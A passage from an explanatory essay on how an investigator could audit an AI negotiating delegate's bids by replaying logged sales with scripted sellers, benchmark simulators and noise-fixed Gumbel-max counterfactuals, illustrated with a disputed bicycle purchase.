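The delegate's bids will vary from run to run because its words do. If the bids have a standard deviation of $15 and the investigator runs each script 20 times, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/20), or just under $5. The estimate of *w* is then 0.25, give or take about 0.08. Scripts that differed by only $10 would produce a gap of $2.50, which 20 runs of each couldn't distinguish from chance. Extreme scripts therefore give a more precise estimate of *w*, although real sellers seldom behave that way.

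The stubborn seller also helps the investigator find β. An imitating delegate has nothing to copy when the seller never moves, so any concession it makes must come from something else, most likely elapsed time. For a purely time-dependent delegate that opened at its minimum, doubling the elapsed time multiplies the total concession by 2<sup>1/β</sup>. If the delegate opened at $700, then bid $740 and later $780 after twice the elapsed time, its total concession doubled from $40 to $80, so β is 1. Bids of $789 and $826 at those same times would give a factor of about 1.41 and a β of 2. The investigator can do this calculation without knowing the delegate's limit or deadline.

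A short test would still misclassify some agents as time-dependent. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) notes that the original classification treated β as a constant chosen by the designer, while most modern methods adjust it to the opponent's behaviour. One such method classifies the opponent's concessions as accelerating, decelerating or steady and changes the agent's concession curve accordingly. An investigator could test for this adjustment with two scripts that cut the price by the same total, one by $20, $40 and $60 and the other by $60, $40 and $20.

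An agent may also change its behaviour near the deadline, which replays of the opening rounds would not show. Nice Tit-for-Tat, a competition agent used as an opponent in *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains*, reciprocates for most of the negotiation. Close to the deadline, it waits for an offer that it doesn't expect the other side to improve on, then accepts it.

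### The replies the log doesn't contain

The bicycle buyer may object that she didn't negotiate with a script. She wants to know how her own sale would have gone if the delegate had been firmer, and she can't find that out from the log. The seller answered a bid of $740 with $920, but nobody knows how he would have answered the replayed delegate's bid of $700. Every multi-turn replay has this problem from the first changed bid onwards, and there are four ways to deal with it.

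The investigator can stop the replay after one turn. She changes the seller's $960 to $1,000 and records the delegate's next bid. Apart from the edited message, everything the delegate sees really happened, so the result shows how it would have responded at that point in that sale. Repeating this at each turn of the log would show whether the delegate imitates the seller more at some stages than at others. But a single turn can't show whether a delegate that held firm in one round would have conceded two rounds later. And a delegate that copies the seller's move from two turns back won't respond to a change in his latest message, so she would wrongly class it as time-dependent.

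She could instead keep the logged replies and let the run continue. Suppose she changes $960 to $1,000 and leaves the later prices of $920 and $880 in place. A delegate that raises its bid by the amount of each price cut bids $700 after the changed message. When the price then falls from $1,000 to $920, it raises its bid by $80 to $780, the same as in the log. If she compared only the later bids, she would conclude that the seller's refusal to lower the price had made no difference. The seller may also thank the delegate for an increase it never made, because the later messages keep their original wording.

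Logged replies are still correct if the seller's behaviour doesn't depend on the delegate's, as with a shop that lowers its prices on a timetable. They are also usable as long as the replayed delegate sends the same messages as the original. Otherwise, the run shows only how the delegate responds to a fixed series of messages, and its final price doesn't estimate what the buyer would have paid.

A scripted or simulated seller at least gives replies that fit the delegate's new bids. The result describes how the delegate behaves against a particular kind of seller, and the investigator can compare several delegates by running each against the same seller. The result applies to the original sale only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real seller. She could try to fit the simulation to the real seller's logged prices, but they are as ambiguous as the delegate's bids. Steady cuts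 of $40 could come from a seller who follows a timetable or from one who matches the buyer's increases.

If the seller also used an AI agent, the investigator may be able to restore both agents at the branch point and let them continue, much as Anthropic re-ran both sides in Project Swap. This is the only remedy that directly supports a claim about what these two negotiators would have done. It needs more runs because both agents introduce chance, and the final price reflects both agents' rules. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of benchmarks that pit two language models against each other, since a poor result may be due to either model. The seller may also refuse consent, because the replays would expose his agent's limit as well as the buyer's. A human seller can't be restored to the branch point, because he remembers the rest of the sale.

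One-turn replays of the real log are the safest evidence about the buyer's complaint. Scripted counterparties are better for learning how the delegate concedes in general, and they work best when the investigator knows exactly what they are doing.

### A counterparty with known rules

TERMS-Bench, a test bed that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, goes furthest in this direction. It runs new negotiations instead of branching from old logs, but it shows how much an investigator can learn from a counterparty she wrote herself.

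Each simulated counterparty has a hidden type made up of a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. When a simulated seller makes a counteroffer, his new price is

*p*<sub>new</sub> = *p*<sub>old</sub> − λ(*p*<sub>old</sub> − *r*) + noise

where *r* is his reservation price and λ is the share of the remaining distance that he gives up. A seller at $920 with a reservation price of $800 and a λ of 0.25 would move to $890, before noise. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ, and an aggressive stance lowers it. Another term depends on how much the tested agent has been conceding. The simulator then adjusts the price if necessary so that the seller never goes below *r* or takes back a concession. His chance of accepting an offer is zero if it is worse than *r*. Above that, it rises with the price, his urgency and the time elapsed.

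Zhang and colleagues used six families of counterparty, including one with noisy prices and one that bargains hard. The families differ in how strongly they react to the agent's recent behaviour and in whether their language reveals their stance. Each family was run for 100 episodes in each of three situations: a deal was possible, a deal was possible and the counterparty was in more of a hurry, or no deal was possible. Every agent faced the same 1,800 episodes, with the same random draws inside the simulator. An investigator working from a real log would have to infer from the seller's behaviour how much of it was due to chance.

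When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69 per cent of the available gain on average, GPT-5.5 captured 61 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 19 per cent. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent of the possible deals, the highest rate of any model, but captured only 52 per cent of the gain. A simple program that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining range with each offer captured 39 per cent, about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. No model earned more than about 77 per cent of what the best policy against this simulator would have earned.

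These figures show that some agents conceded badly but not why. Runs that gave agents the correct probabilities for the counterparty's type, or the type itself, suggest that the causes differed between agents. The correct probabilities made GPT-4o-mini's results slightly worse. Even with the type revealed, 98 per cent of its gap to the best policy remained, so its problem was how it used information. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1 per cent of its gap when it received the correct probabilities. Once it knew the type, it did slightly better than the reference policy, which is possible because Zhang and colleagues computed that policy on a simplified grid. For Claude Opus 4.6, 18 per cent of the gap came from inference, 53 per cent from remaining uncertainty and 29 per cent from poor use of what it knew.

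An investigator could apply this method to a logged sale by replaying it and telling the delegate the scripted seller's lowest price. If the delegate still raised its bids at the same pace, it would be hard to attribute the original price to poor information about the seller.

The agents also seemed to learn little from the counterparty's concessions. The errors in every leading model's reported beliefs about the counterparty's type stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. All 13 agents captured less of the gain when the counterparty's tone reflected its real stance, although the difference was clearly distinguishable from zero for only nine. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents giving away too much in response to warm language and handling pressure badly. If so, the investigator should use the same wording in her stubborn and yielding scripts and vary only the price. Otherwise she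 could mistake a reaction to tone for imitation.

The strongest support for measuring a concession strategy is that each agent had a stable style. Zhang and colleagues sorted the agents into five types by the average path of their offers, how often they closed the deal themselves and how much they gained. The first type opened far from the counterparty and held its position, the second opened far away and then conceded, and the third took a middle course. The fourth mostly accepted, and the fifth mostly refused. Each agent varied much less across the six families than the agents differed from one another, and none changed type between families.

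This suggests that an agent's concession strategy, measured against one scripted seller, will help predict its bids against another. The agents may still have been responding to their counterparties, because an agent that matched every price cut would follow much the same average path against any group of counterparties that conceded at similar speeds. Comparing an agent's bids against a stubborn seller with its bids against a yielding one would better test whether it imitates the seller's concessions.

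How an agent conceded also didn't predict whether it respected its reservation price. GLM-5.1 held out strongly when a deal was possible but sometimes went past its reservation price when no deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but stayed within its reservation price. An investigator therefore needs both the acceptance curve and the scripted sellers.

The ranking of agents changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 11 models they retested. In another version, where the agent was a merchant buying stock to resell, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios, while the best fixed-percentage program earned $48,776. But the counterparty followed the same rules throughout, so these results are stronger evidence about new products than about new kinds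 of seller.

Two features of the set-up also limit what it can show about a delegate like the buyer's. Zhang and colleagues ran each episode once at temperature 0, so they measured how agents varied between situations but not how one agent varies across repeats of the same situation. Their rules also barred both sides from taking back concessions, so a delegate that would punish a stubborn seller by lowering its bid could not do so.

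### How quickly a replay leaves the log

The missing replies would matter less if altered runs stayed close to the original for several turns. The nearest measurement, from agents that use websites, is discouraging. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, carry out tasks on live sites by choosing from a list of available actions. They removed the model's original choice from the list and let it continue. The original and altered runs chose the same action in 28.1 per cent of pairs one step later, and in 22.2 and 27.3 per cent at the next two steps.

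The two runs also reached different pages. One step after the change, the pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The overlap then rose to 0.63 and 0.67, so the runs separated abruptly and didn't keep drifting apart. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

That is probably too pessimistic for most negotiation replays. Removing the chosen action forces the agent to do something else, whereas a delegate that sees $940 instead of $960 may well give the same answer. Aghzal and colleagues also report no unaltered re-runs for comparison, so some of the divergence may come from chance or from changes to the live sites. A delegate negotiating a price also has fewer options. It can accept, refuse or name a price, and that price usually lies between the two latest offers.

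Yet two parties who react to each other can magnify a small change. Suppose the seller makes one extra cut of $20. The delegate passes on a fraction *a* of any extra cut by raising its bid, and the seller passes on a fraction *b* of any extra raise in his next price. His further cuts are then 20*ab*, 20(*ab*)<sup>2</sup> and so on, and his total extra concession is

20 / (1 − *ab*)

If both fractions are one half, the total is about $27 and the effect soon dies out. If both parties match each other in full, the seller cuts an extra $20 in every later round and the replay moves steadily away from the log. If the delegate's bids depend only on the clock, *a* is 0 and the seller has no new bid to react to, so his logged replies stay usable for as long as the delegate keeps bidding. The investigator therefore can't know how long the log will be useful until she has some idea of the strategy she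 is trying to measure.

Acceptance can separate two runs even faster. If the delegate was about to bid $860, it will accept a price of $855, while $865 may lead to several more rounds. A $10 change could therefore have no effect on most turns but determine whether the negotiation ends on one of them. Free text can also make runs diverge, since a single sentence could offend a human seller or make him walk away.

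An investigator can measure the divergence in her own case by replaying the negotiation with and without alterations and comparing how often the delegate's next bid differs from the logged one.

### Choosing where to branch

Branching near the start of the talks gives the predictions of competing explanations more rounds to diverge. In the slow bicycle sale, when the seller is stubborn, the time-dependent and imitating delegates' offers differ by $40 after one round and $160 after four. But by then the investigator has invented four of the seller's replies. Branching late keeps more of the real history and shows how the delegate behaves near its deadline, but leaves fewer rounds to reveal a pattern.

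The slow sale has five delegate turns, so testing two scripts at each turn with 20 runs per script takes 200 short negotiations. This is practical for one disputed purchase but not for a firm with thousands of long logs. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) tried to predict which events in a log are worth replaying without first replaying the log. They removed events from recorded runs one at a time, replayed what followed and scored how much the run changed. They used these scores as the correct answers when training a predictor on 13 features of each event, such as how many other events it was connected to and how uncertain the agent appeared to be.

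A predictor's score was the share of the events with the largest effects that appeared among its five picks. A simple weighted sum of the features found 73 per cent of them. A model built from decision trees, which can use a feature differently in different kinds of log, found 95 per cent in familiar kinds of log and 93 per cent in kinds it hadn't seen. Picking five events at random found 45 per cent. Picking the last five found only 29 per cent, so an investigator who reads only the end of a log could easily miss the events with the largest effects.

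These figures may not carry over to bargaining. The logs came from question answering, arithmetic, summarising and coding, and Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor might perform differently on real agent systems. Their replays were also deterministic, so each event had a single effect. If a delegate's output varied randomly between runs, the same event would have a range of effects, and a turn that looked decisive in one replay might look unimportant in the next.

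Cha and colleagues always removed events, and they expect that correcting or swapping them would produce a different ranking. Deleting a seller's offer leaves the delegate with nothing to answer, whereas the seller could have made an offer $40 higher or lower. A predictor for negotiation logs would need training on replays that changed prices and wording, with enough repeated runs at each turn to average out the delegate's own variation.

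## The view that chance must be held fixed

Averaging over many runs shows what a delegate tends to do, but a buyer with a complaint about one sale had only one run. Her delegate made one set of random draws, and she wants to know what the same draws would have produced if the offer or her instructions had been different. An ordinary replay can't show this, because it changes the random draws along with the offer or instructions.

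### Two questions about one refusal

Suppose the seller's last message in the bicycle sale had been "$910, final offer", the delegate had refused, and the seller had sold the bicycle to someone else. He later mentions that he nearly wrote $900, which the buyer would have been willing to pay. She wants to know whether her delegate refused because of the extra $10 or would have refused $900 as well.

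On its acceptance curve, the delegate accepts $910 in 25 per cent of runs and $900 in 60 per cent. The second figure answers a slightly different question from hers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, which *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies to text. The first level is association, such as a pattern in old logs where lower final offers close more often. The second is intervention, which means setting the price to $900 and observing what follows. The third is the counterfactual, which is about how a particular past event would have turned out if one thing had been different. An intervention produces new observations unconnected to the original run, whereas a counterfactual has to take account of everything that happened in that run, including the refusal of $910.

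An auditor of the delegate's general policy needs only interventions. A firm deciding whether to use the delegate for next year's purchases wants to know how often the delegate will accept $900, and the luck of one past sale is irrelevant. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) is built for this kind of question. It re-runs an agent from a chosen step with fresh randomness and reports a distribution of outcomes with confidence intervals. One of its five operations changes only the random draw at that step, to measure how much the outcome depended on luck there.

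The buyer in the dispute wants to know whether this refusal lost her this bicycle, which is a counterfactual question. Fresh re-runs can fail even the simplest counterfactual test, in which nothing changes. If the investigator replays the $910 offer as it was, the delegate accepts in a quarter of the runs, although it refused in the real sale. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that the standard method for holding chance fixed always reproduces the original outcome when nothing has changed.

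### Separating the luck from the model

That method treats each random choice as a fixed calculation with two inputs, the model's probabilities and some noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel's group developed it for language models independently. The software draws a separate noise value *U<sub>v</sub>* for every token *v* in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability *P<sub>v</sub>*, and picks the token with the highest total:

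next token = argmax<sub>*v*</sub> { log *P<sub>v</sub>* + *U<sub>v</sub>* }

The *Gumbel-max* method draws its noise from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−e<sup>−*x*</sup>). With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the output is statistically the same as that of any other correct sampler.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the delegate's whole reply is one token, "accept" or "refuse". At $910 the log-probabilities are −1.39 for accepting and −0.29 for refusing. If the noise values were 0.9 and 0.4, the totals were −0.49 and 0.11, so the delegate refused. The investigator changes the price to $900 and keeps the noise. The log-probabilities become −0.51 and −0.92, and the totals become 0.39 and −0.52, so the delegate accepts. With these draws, the buyer missed out on the bicycle because of the extra $10. If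 the noise values had been −0.2 and 1.1, the delegate would have refused at both prices.

A real reply has many tokens, so the investigator repeats this at each position. She first needs the noise, which Chatzi's group records when the original text is generated. Instead of storing a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step, they save the state of the random number generator, a short list of integers from which the software can reproduce the noise.

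If nobody saved those states, the investigator can use Ravfogel and colleagues' method to infer noise compatible with the log. At each position, she draws a total (log-probability plus noise) for the selected token, then draws a total for every other token, restricted to values below the selected token's. Subtracting the log-probabilities leaves a set of noise values that would have produced the logged text. Many such sets exist, and she can draw as many as she likes.

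She then edits the prompt, and the model computes new probabilities. The software adds the old noise, picks the highest total, appends that token and moves to the next position. If the new reply is longer than the logged one, the software uses fresh noise for the extra tokens. This assumes that the same text gives the same probabilities on replay, which differences in hardware and software can prevent.

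Chatzi and colleagues point out that restarting the random number generator from its original seed doesn't hold chance fixed if the replay begins partway through a message, because the draw first used for the opening word is then used for a later one. In their example, a model says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If an experimenter changes "blue" to "purple" and continues with new random draws, the model might thank the user for asking. With the original draws, it keeps the structure of its first answer and says that purple is the colour of lavender.

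They tested this on 2,000 questions people had asked chatbots. They changed one word in the first half of each answer and, separately, one word in the second half, then regenerated the rest. For both Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, the new text was closer to the original with reused noise than with fresh noise.

The reply can still change when the noise is reused. In one story, a captain called Lyra finds a golden island and loses everything. When the experimenters renamed her Maeve and kept the noise, the story began with the same words but ended with her lost love returning. A replayed delegate could likewise open with its original sentence and end with a different price. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to student writing. It replays recorded noise under a prompt that asks for a different score, and an adjustable weight controls how closely the new essay follows the old one.

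### From 60 per cent to 47 per cent

If the log contains the noise, the investigator can give the buyer a yes or a no. Otherwise, she has to average over all the draws that could have led to the refusal. When there are only two possible replies, only the noise for accepting minus the noise for refusing matters. She can treat this difference as 100 equally likely levels of luck, ranked from most to least favourable to acceptance.

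The delegate accepts $910 at the best 25 levels. At $900 it accepts at those 25 and at the next 35. At the remaining 40 it refuses both prices. The log records a refusal of $910, which rules out the best 25 levels. Of the 75 that are left, 35 lead to acceptance at $900, so the probability that the delegate would have accepted is

(0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47

The figure is lower than the 60 per cent from fresh re-runs because the refusal is evidence of an unlucky draw. If the delegate had instead accepted $910 in the real sale, that would be evidence of a lucky draw, and with the noise held fixed it would certainly have accepted $900. Fresh re-runs would still give 60 per cent.

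The two methods agree when the logged decision gives no information about luck. In the original bicycle sale, the delegate accepted $850, as it did in all 20 of the investigator's runs. An acceptance that happens at every level of luck doesn't rule out any level, so both methods give 60 per cent for $900.

The noise-fixed figure is also harder to estimate precisely, because it combines two measured shares. With 20 runs at each price, its standard error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for the 60 per cent figure. The investigator would need a few hundred runs at each price to reliably distinguish 47 per cent from 60. If she has the model's weights and the decision depends on a single token, she can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from runs.

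### What behaviour can't confirm

The calculation assumes that any luck good enough for acceptance at $910 is also good enough at $900. The acceptance rates don't establish this assumption, which is called *monotonicity*. A delegate could have the same acceptance curve but accept only $900 at 60 levels of luck, accept only $910 at another 25, and refuse both at the last 15. After it refused $910, the chance that it would have accepted $900 would be 60/75, or 80 per cent. Such a delegate would be perverse, but no number of fresh re-runs could rule it out, because each run shows the reply to one price under one draw.

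Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that the estimate that assumes monotonicity is still a valid lower bound when monotonicity fails. The buyer's figure therefore lies between 47 and 80 per cent. She would get 60 per cent if luck at one price were independent of luck at the other. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how to find such bounds by searching over every counterfactual distribution that fits the data, and how further knowledge about causes can narrow them.

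The floor still holds even if no hidden quantity settled the delegate's choice in advance. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) replaces monotonicity with the weaker condition that the change never makes the outcome less likely in any hidden state. Under this condition, the classical formula gives the lower end of an interval. The investigator can check whether the data are compatible with the condition. If acceptance became rarer as the price fell, for example, the condition would be false.

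With more than two possible replies, monotonicity no longer settles the answer. Suppose the delegate can also make a counteroffer, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | At $910 | At $900 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 25% | 60% |
| Counteroffer | 50% | 25% |
| Refuse outright | 25% | 15% |

The delegate answered $910 with a counteroffer. A common alternative to Gumbel-max, *inverse transform sampling*, lists the replies in a fixed order, draws one number between 0 and 1, and picks the first reply at which the running total of probabilities reaches that number. If the list runs accept, counteroffer, refuse, the delegate's number was between 0.25 and 0.75. At $900, any number up to 0.60 leads to acceptance, so the chance that the delegate would have accepted $900 is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.50, or 70 per cent. If counteroffers come first in the list, the chance is 50 per cent. With Gumbel noise,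 it is about 49 per cent. All three samplers give each reply the same probability in fresh runs.

Ravfogel's group prefer Gumbel-max partly because an answer shouldn't depend on the order of a list. Gumbel-max also has *counterfactual stability*, which means that the reply can switch from the original to another only if the change multiplied the other's probability by a larger factor than the original's. With two possible replies, this amounts to monotonicity. Other noise models are stable too, so the group add an argument from the psychology of choice. In a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, a person adds independent noise to the strength of each option and takes the strongest. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens in this way and its probabilities take their usual form, the noise must be Gumbel. But this argument assumes that the language model chooses as Thurstone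 described, and nothing in a delegate's behaviour shows that it does.

A developer could remove the uncertainty by building the delegate with a known sampler and saving its states, as Chatzi and colleagues do. The result of a noise-fixed replay would then be a fact about that software, but it is less clear how much that fact should count in a dispute. Two firms could sell delegates with the same model and the same acceptance curve, and one buyer could win her complaint while the other lost, only because the firms' software turned random numbers into words differently. A buyer might reply that luck decides many real disputes and that she is entitled to know what her own luck would have brought.

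If no such record exists, *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recommends reporting a range instead of trusting one noise model. Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful, sometimes running from 0 to 1, so the paper adds two assumptions to narrow it. In the bicycle case, the width depends on which prices the investigator compares. The delegate accepts $930 in 5 per cent of cases and $870 in 95 per cent. If it refused $930, the chance that it would have accepted $870 is between 95 and 100 per cent under any noise model. The choice of model matters most at prices where the delegate's answers are most mixed, and a buyer is also likely to complain about bad luck at those prices.

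### If the user had asked for something else

The buyer may also wonder whether she would have got the bicycle if she had typed $950, or told the delegate that she needed it by Monday. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) built a method for this kind of question in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* and tested it on an agent that controls a mobile phone network.

In their set-up, an operator types a request, and Llama 3 8B turns it into settings for a base station: how many users to serve, how to share capacity among them, how much traffic to carry and for how long. The network runs with those settings and returns measurements of speed and delay, and the model writes a report for the operator. GPT-4 produced 300 requests, each paired with an edited version that changed one or more settings. A detailed emulator stood in for the real network, so the experimenters could run each edited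 request with the original random seed and treat the result as the true counterfactual.

The method has to hold two kinds of chance fixed. The model's noise is known because the software generated it by Gumbel-max sampling. The network's noise, such as the fading of radio signals, is hidden, so the method has to infer it. For this, the experimenters ran a simpler simulator of the same network many times with known noise and trained a neural network to infer the noise from the settings and measurements. The agent then answers the edited request with its original noise, and the simulator runs the new settings with the inferred noise.

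Over 100 test cases, the noise-fixed method had an average error of 0.15 for predicted speed and 0.35 for delay. Fresh runs of the edited request had errors of 0.28 and 0.52, even though they used the emulated "real" network and the noise-fixed method had only the simplified simulator. Fresh runs in the simulator did worst, with errors of 0.33 and 0.60. When GPT-4 compared the written reports with the true counterfactual, it chose the noise-fixed one as the best match in 92 per cent of cases.

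These results show that the inference step works, but they can't show that Gumbel noise is the right account of chance, because the experimenters defined the true answer as a run that shares the original randomness. A fresh run uses new randomness, so it would be surprising if it came closer to that answer.

Since the inferred noise is uncertain, Farzaneh and colleagues also produce sets of answers. They sample the noise repeatedly and write a report for each sample, discard reports that are poor or nearly repeat an earlier one, and stop when the best is good enough. They set the thresholds for discarding and stopping on 150 pairs with known answers. The user chooses an error rate, and the calibration guarantees, with high confidence, that the share of sets without an adequate answer will not exceed it. In tests on the other 150 pairs, the actual error rate closely followed the chosen one.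 A buyer might receive a set containing a deal at $870, a deal at $890 and no deal, and the spread would be a reason for her not to rely heavily on any one of them.

### What a seller lacks

A network simulator follows known rules about radio signals and traffic, but we have no comparable model of the man selling the bicycle. His hidden state includes his reservation price, his mood and whether another buyer had called that morning, and a short exchange of messages reveals little of it. When Farzaneh and colleagues varied the network simulator's realism over four levels, errors grew as the simulator became less realistic, because an unrealistic simulator leads the method to infer the wrong noise.

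The calibrated sets are even harder to obtain. They require many cases in which someone knows the true counterfactual, and nobody can rerun a human seller with the same mood and a different message. *Look Back* (2026) suggests a partial solution. It trains models to edit a real outcome to show what a different action would have led to. Where possible, the models learn from pairs of outcomes that share noise. Otherwise, they learn from unpaired data by running an ordinary predictive model backwards to infer the noise. A marketplace with thousands of logs could train such a model of its sellers, but the answers would depend on how well the model represented the sellers' hidden reasons.

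The difficulty shrinks when the counterparty is another AI agent whose owner has saved its random states, since both sides can replay with their own noise. It disappears when only a single turn is replayed, such as the delegate's reply to $900 instead of $910, because that requires only the delegate's noise. Farzaneh and colleagues studied single exchanges with one agent and left longer conversations and multiple agents to future work.

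### The same words with a different meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the method keeps the wrong thing fixed. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods. Option 1 is to face the bear, option 2 to hide and option 3 to run away, and the agent picks option 2. An investigator then asks what the agent would have done had it met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. The noise that led the agent to pick the token "2" makes it more likely to pick "2" again, so the replay tends to make a cautious agent look reckless.

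The same problem can arise with prices. Suppose the seller says "$910, final offer", the delegate replies "$890", and the investigator then replays the exchange with the seller's price changed to $890. Reusing the noise makes the delegate more likely to write "$890" again. In the original exchange that was an attempt to get $20 off, but in the replay it matches the seller's price and would close the sale under AgenticPay's rules. Free text adds another problem because the noise is tied to positions in the message. If the new reply has one extra word near the beginning, the noise that originally helped choose the price now helps choose a neighbouring word.

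The remedy is to hold fixed the chance behind what the reply meant. The investigator first sorts replies into categories, such as cautious and reckless, using a rule that takes the situation into account. She then infers the random noise behind the logged reply's category and applies it to the new situation, which gives a probability for each category. Finally, she samples a reply from those the agent would normally give in the new situation, weighted towards the categories these probabilities favour. Pona and colleagues' method needs only samples of the agent's output, so it also works on a model whose internal probabilities are hidden.

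The 47 per cent calculation already has this form, because it depends only on whether each reply accepted or refused, not on the wording. If the buyer wants to see the message her delegate would have sent, the investigator can draw one from the delegate's usual replies at $900, picking an acceptance with probability 0.47 and otherwise a refusal.

Pona and colleagues also prove that their counterfactual answers, averaged over all possible noise, equal the result of fresh re-runs. The bicycle figures show why. The delegate accepts $910 in a quarter of runs, and would have accepted $900 in all of those. It refuses $910 in the other three quarters, and would have accepted $900 in 47 per cent of those. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.467, which is 0.60. A method whose average didn't match the re-runs would contradict the delegate's observed behaviour. But a match doesn't identify the right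 noise model, since the perverse delegate gives the same average, 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

In their experiments, the new method kept the category of the original text much more often than fixing token noise did. When they changed the last word of Reddit comments and regenerated what followed with Llama 3.2 1B, the most likely emotion differed from the original in 5 per cent of cases with the new method and 37 per cent with fixed token noise. For biographies that GPT-2 XL wrote before and after they adjusted the gender of its subjects, the profession changed in 4 per cent of cases instead of 40.

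A low rate of change is a sensible goal when the edit shouldn't affect the category, as with gender and profession, but a poor one for a replayed offer, because a cut from $910 to $870 should turn many refusals into acceptances. The figures support the claim that token noise can lose the meaning of a reply, but they don't show that the categories give the right answer about a sale.

The investigator also has to choose the categories, and Pona and colleagues warn that a few broad ones may hide important differences while too many are hard to interpret. With the probabilities in the table above and Gumbel noise, a delegate that answered $910 with a counteroffer would have had a 49 per cent chance of accepting $900, and one that refused $910 outright would have had a 43 per cent chance. Counting both replies as "refused" gives 47 per cent. The difference is small here, but a buyer and a seller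 in a dispute would have reason to prefer different categories, so they should agree on them before anyone runs the replay.

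## The view that there is no fixed rule to recover

Replaying the bicycle log with other prices, other sellers or the original random draws assumes that the delegate had a decision rule before the investigation, which a sceptic can deny. The buyer's reservation price comes from what the bicycle is worth to her and what else she could do with the money. The delegate won't ride the bicycle and has no money of its own, so nothing outside the text of the negotiation gives it a limit. That text includes the "$900" in its instructions, the seller's opening price and his tone, and the model computes its reply from all of it together.

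On this view, an investigator who varies the final price will always get some acceptance curve, because the model always replies. A midpoint of $903 describes how the delegate responds to one text. If the seller had opened higher or phrased his last message differently, the midpoint might have been $890 or $925, and none of these figures would be the delegate's true limit.

### Preferences that people construct

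Psychologists made this argument about people long before anyone applied it to language models. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people who chose a safe gamble over a risky one put a higher price on the risky one. If people looked up a stored value for each gamble, they should have ranked the gambles the same way both times. The theory of *constructed preferences* holds that people often work out what they want only when someone asks, so the form of the question affects the answer.

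Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported six experiments in which an arbitrary number, or *anchor*, strongly influenced what people would pay for familiar products. Some of the anchors came from participants' own social security numbers, which have no bearing on a product's value. Experience with a product didn't weaken the effect. Yet participants' later valuations rose and fell sensibly with the quality or quantity on offer. Ariely and colleagues concluded that a demand curve can appear to reflect stable preferences even when its overall level is arbitrary.

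An acceptance curve could mislead an investigator in the same way. Suppose the seller's opening price sets the delegate's threshold, and the delegate then accepts cheaper final offers more often. The investigator would get a smooth, falling curve with a clear midpoint, just as she would from a delegate with a firm limit of its own. To tell the two apart, she has to change the opening price and see whether the curve moves.

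### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues, in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied how far agents' private goals determine their agreements. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, covering its price, model, colour, warranty, delivery date and five other terms. Each agent's utility from a contract *x* was a weighted sum:

*U*(*x*) = θ · φ(*x*)

Here φ(*x*) expresses the terms as numbers between 0 and 1, and θ contains the agent's private weights, which the experimenters drew at random for each trial. They rescaled utility so that walking away scored 0 and the agent's ideal contract scored 1. In some trials, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

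The agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about each other. A separate language model read their private reasoning and recorded what each agent thought the other wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers' accuracy rose above about 0.7 by the middle of the talks. Informed sellers improved more slowly, and even agents without the list did better than chance.

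This knowledge did little to help the agents that had it. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average utility fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. When only the buyer had it, the buyer's utility rose by 0.016, about the size of its standard error. Sellers did move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. But sellers got almost nothing in return for their concessions. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead.

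Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. The agreements were no more efficient, and among fully informed agents the share of failed talks rose from 13 to 20 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 produced most of the same patterns, although its buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's.

The best evidence for this view comes from 123 negotiations over a sedan. The final price was closely related to the first price either side proposed, but only weakly related to the weight each agent supposedly put on price.

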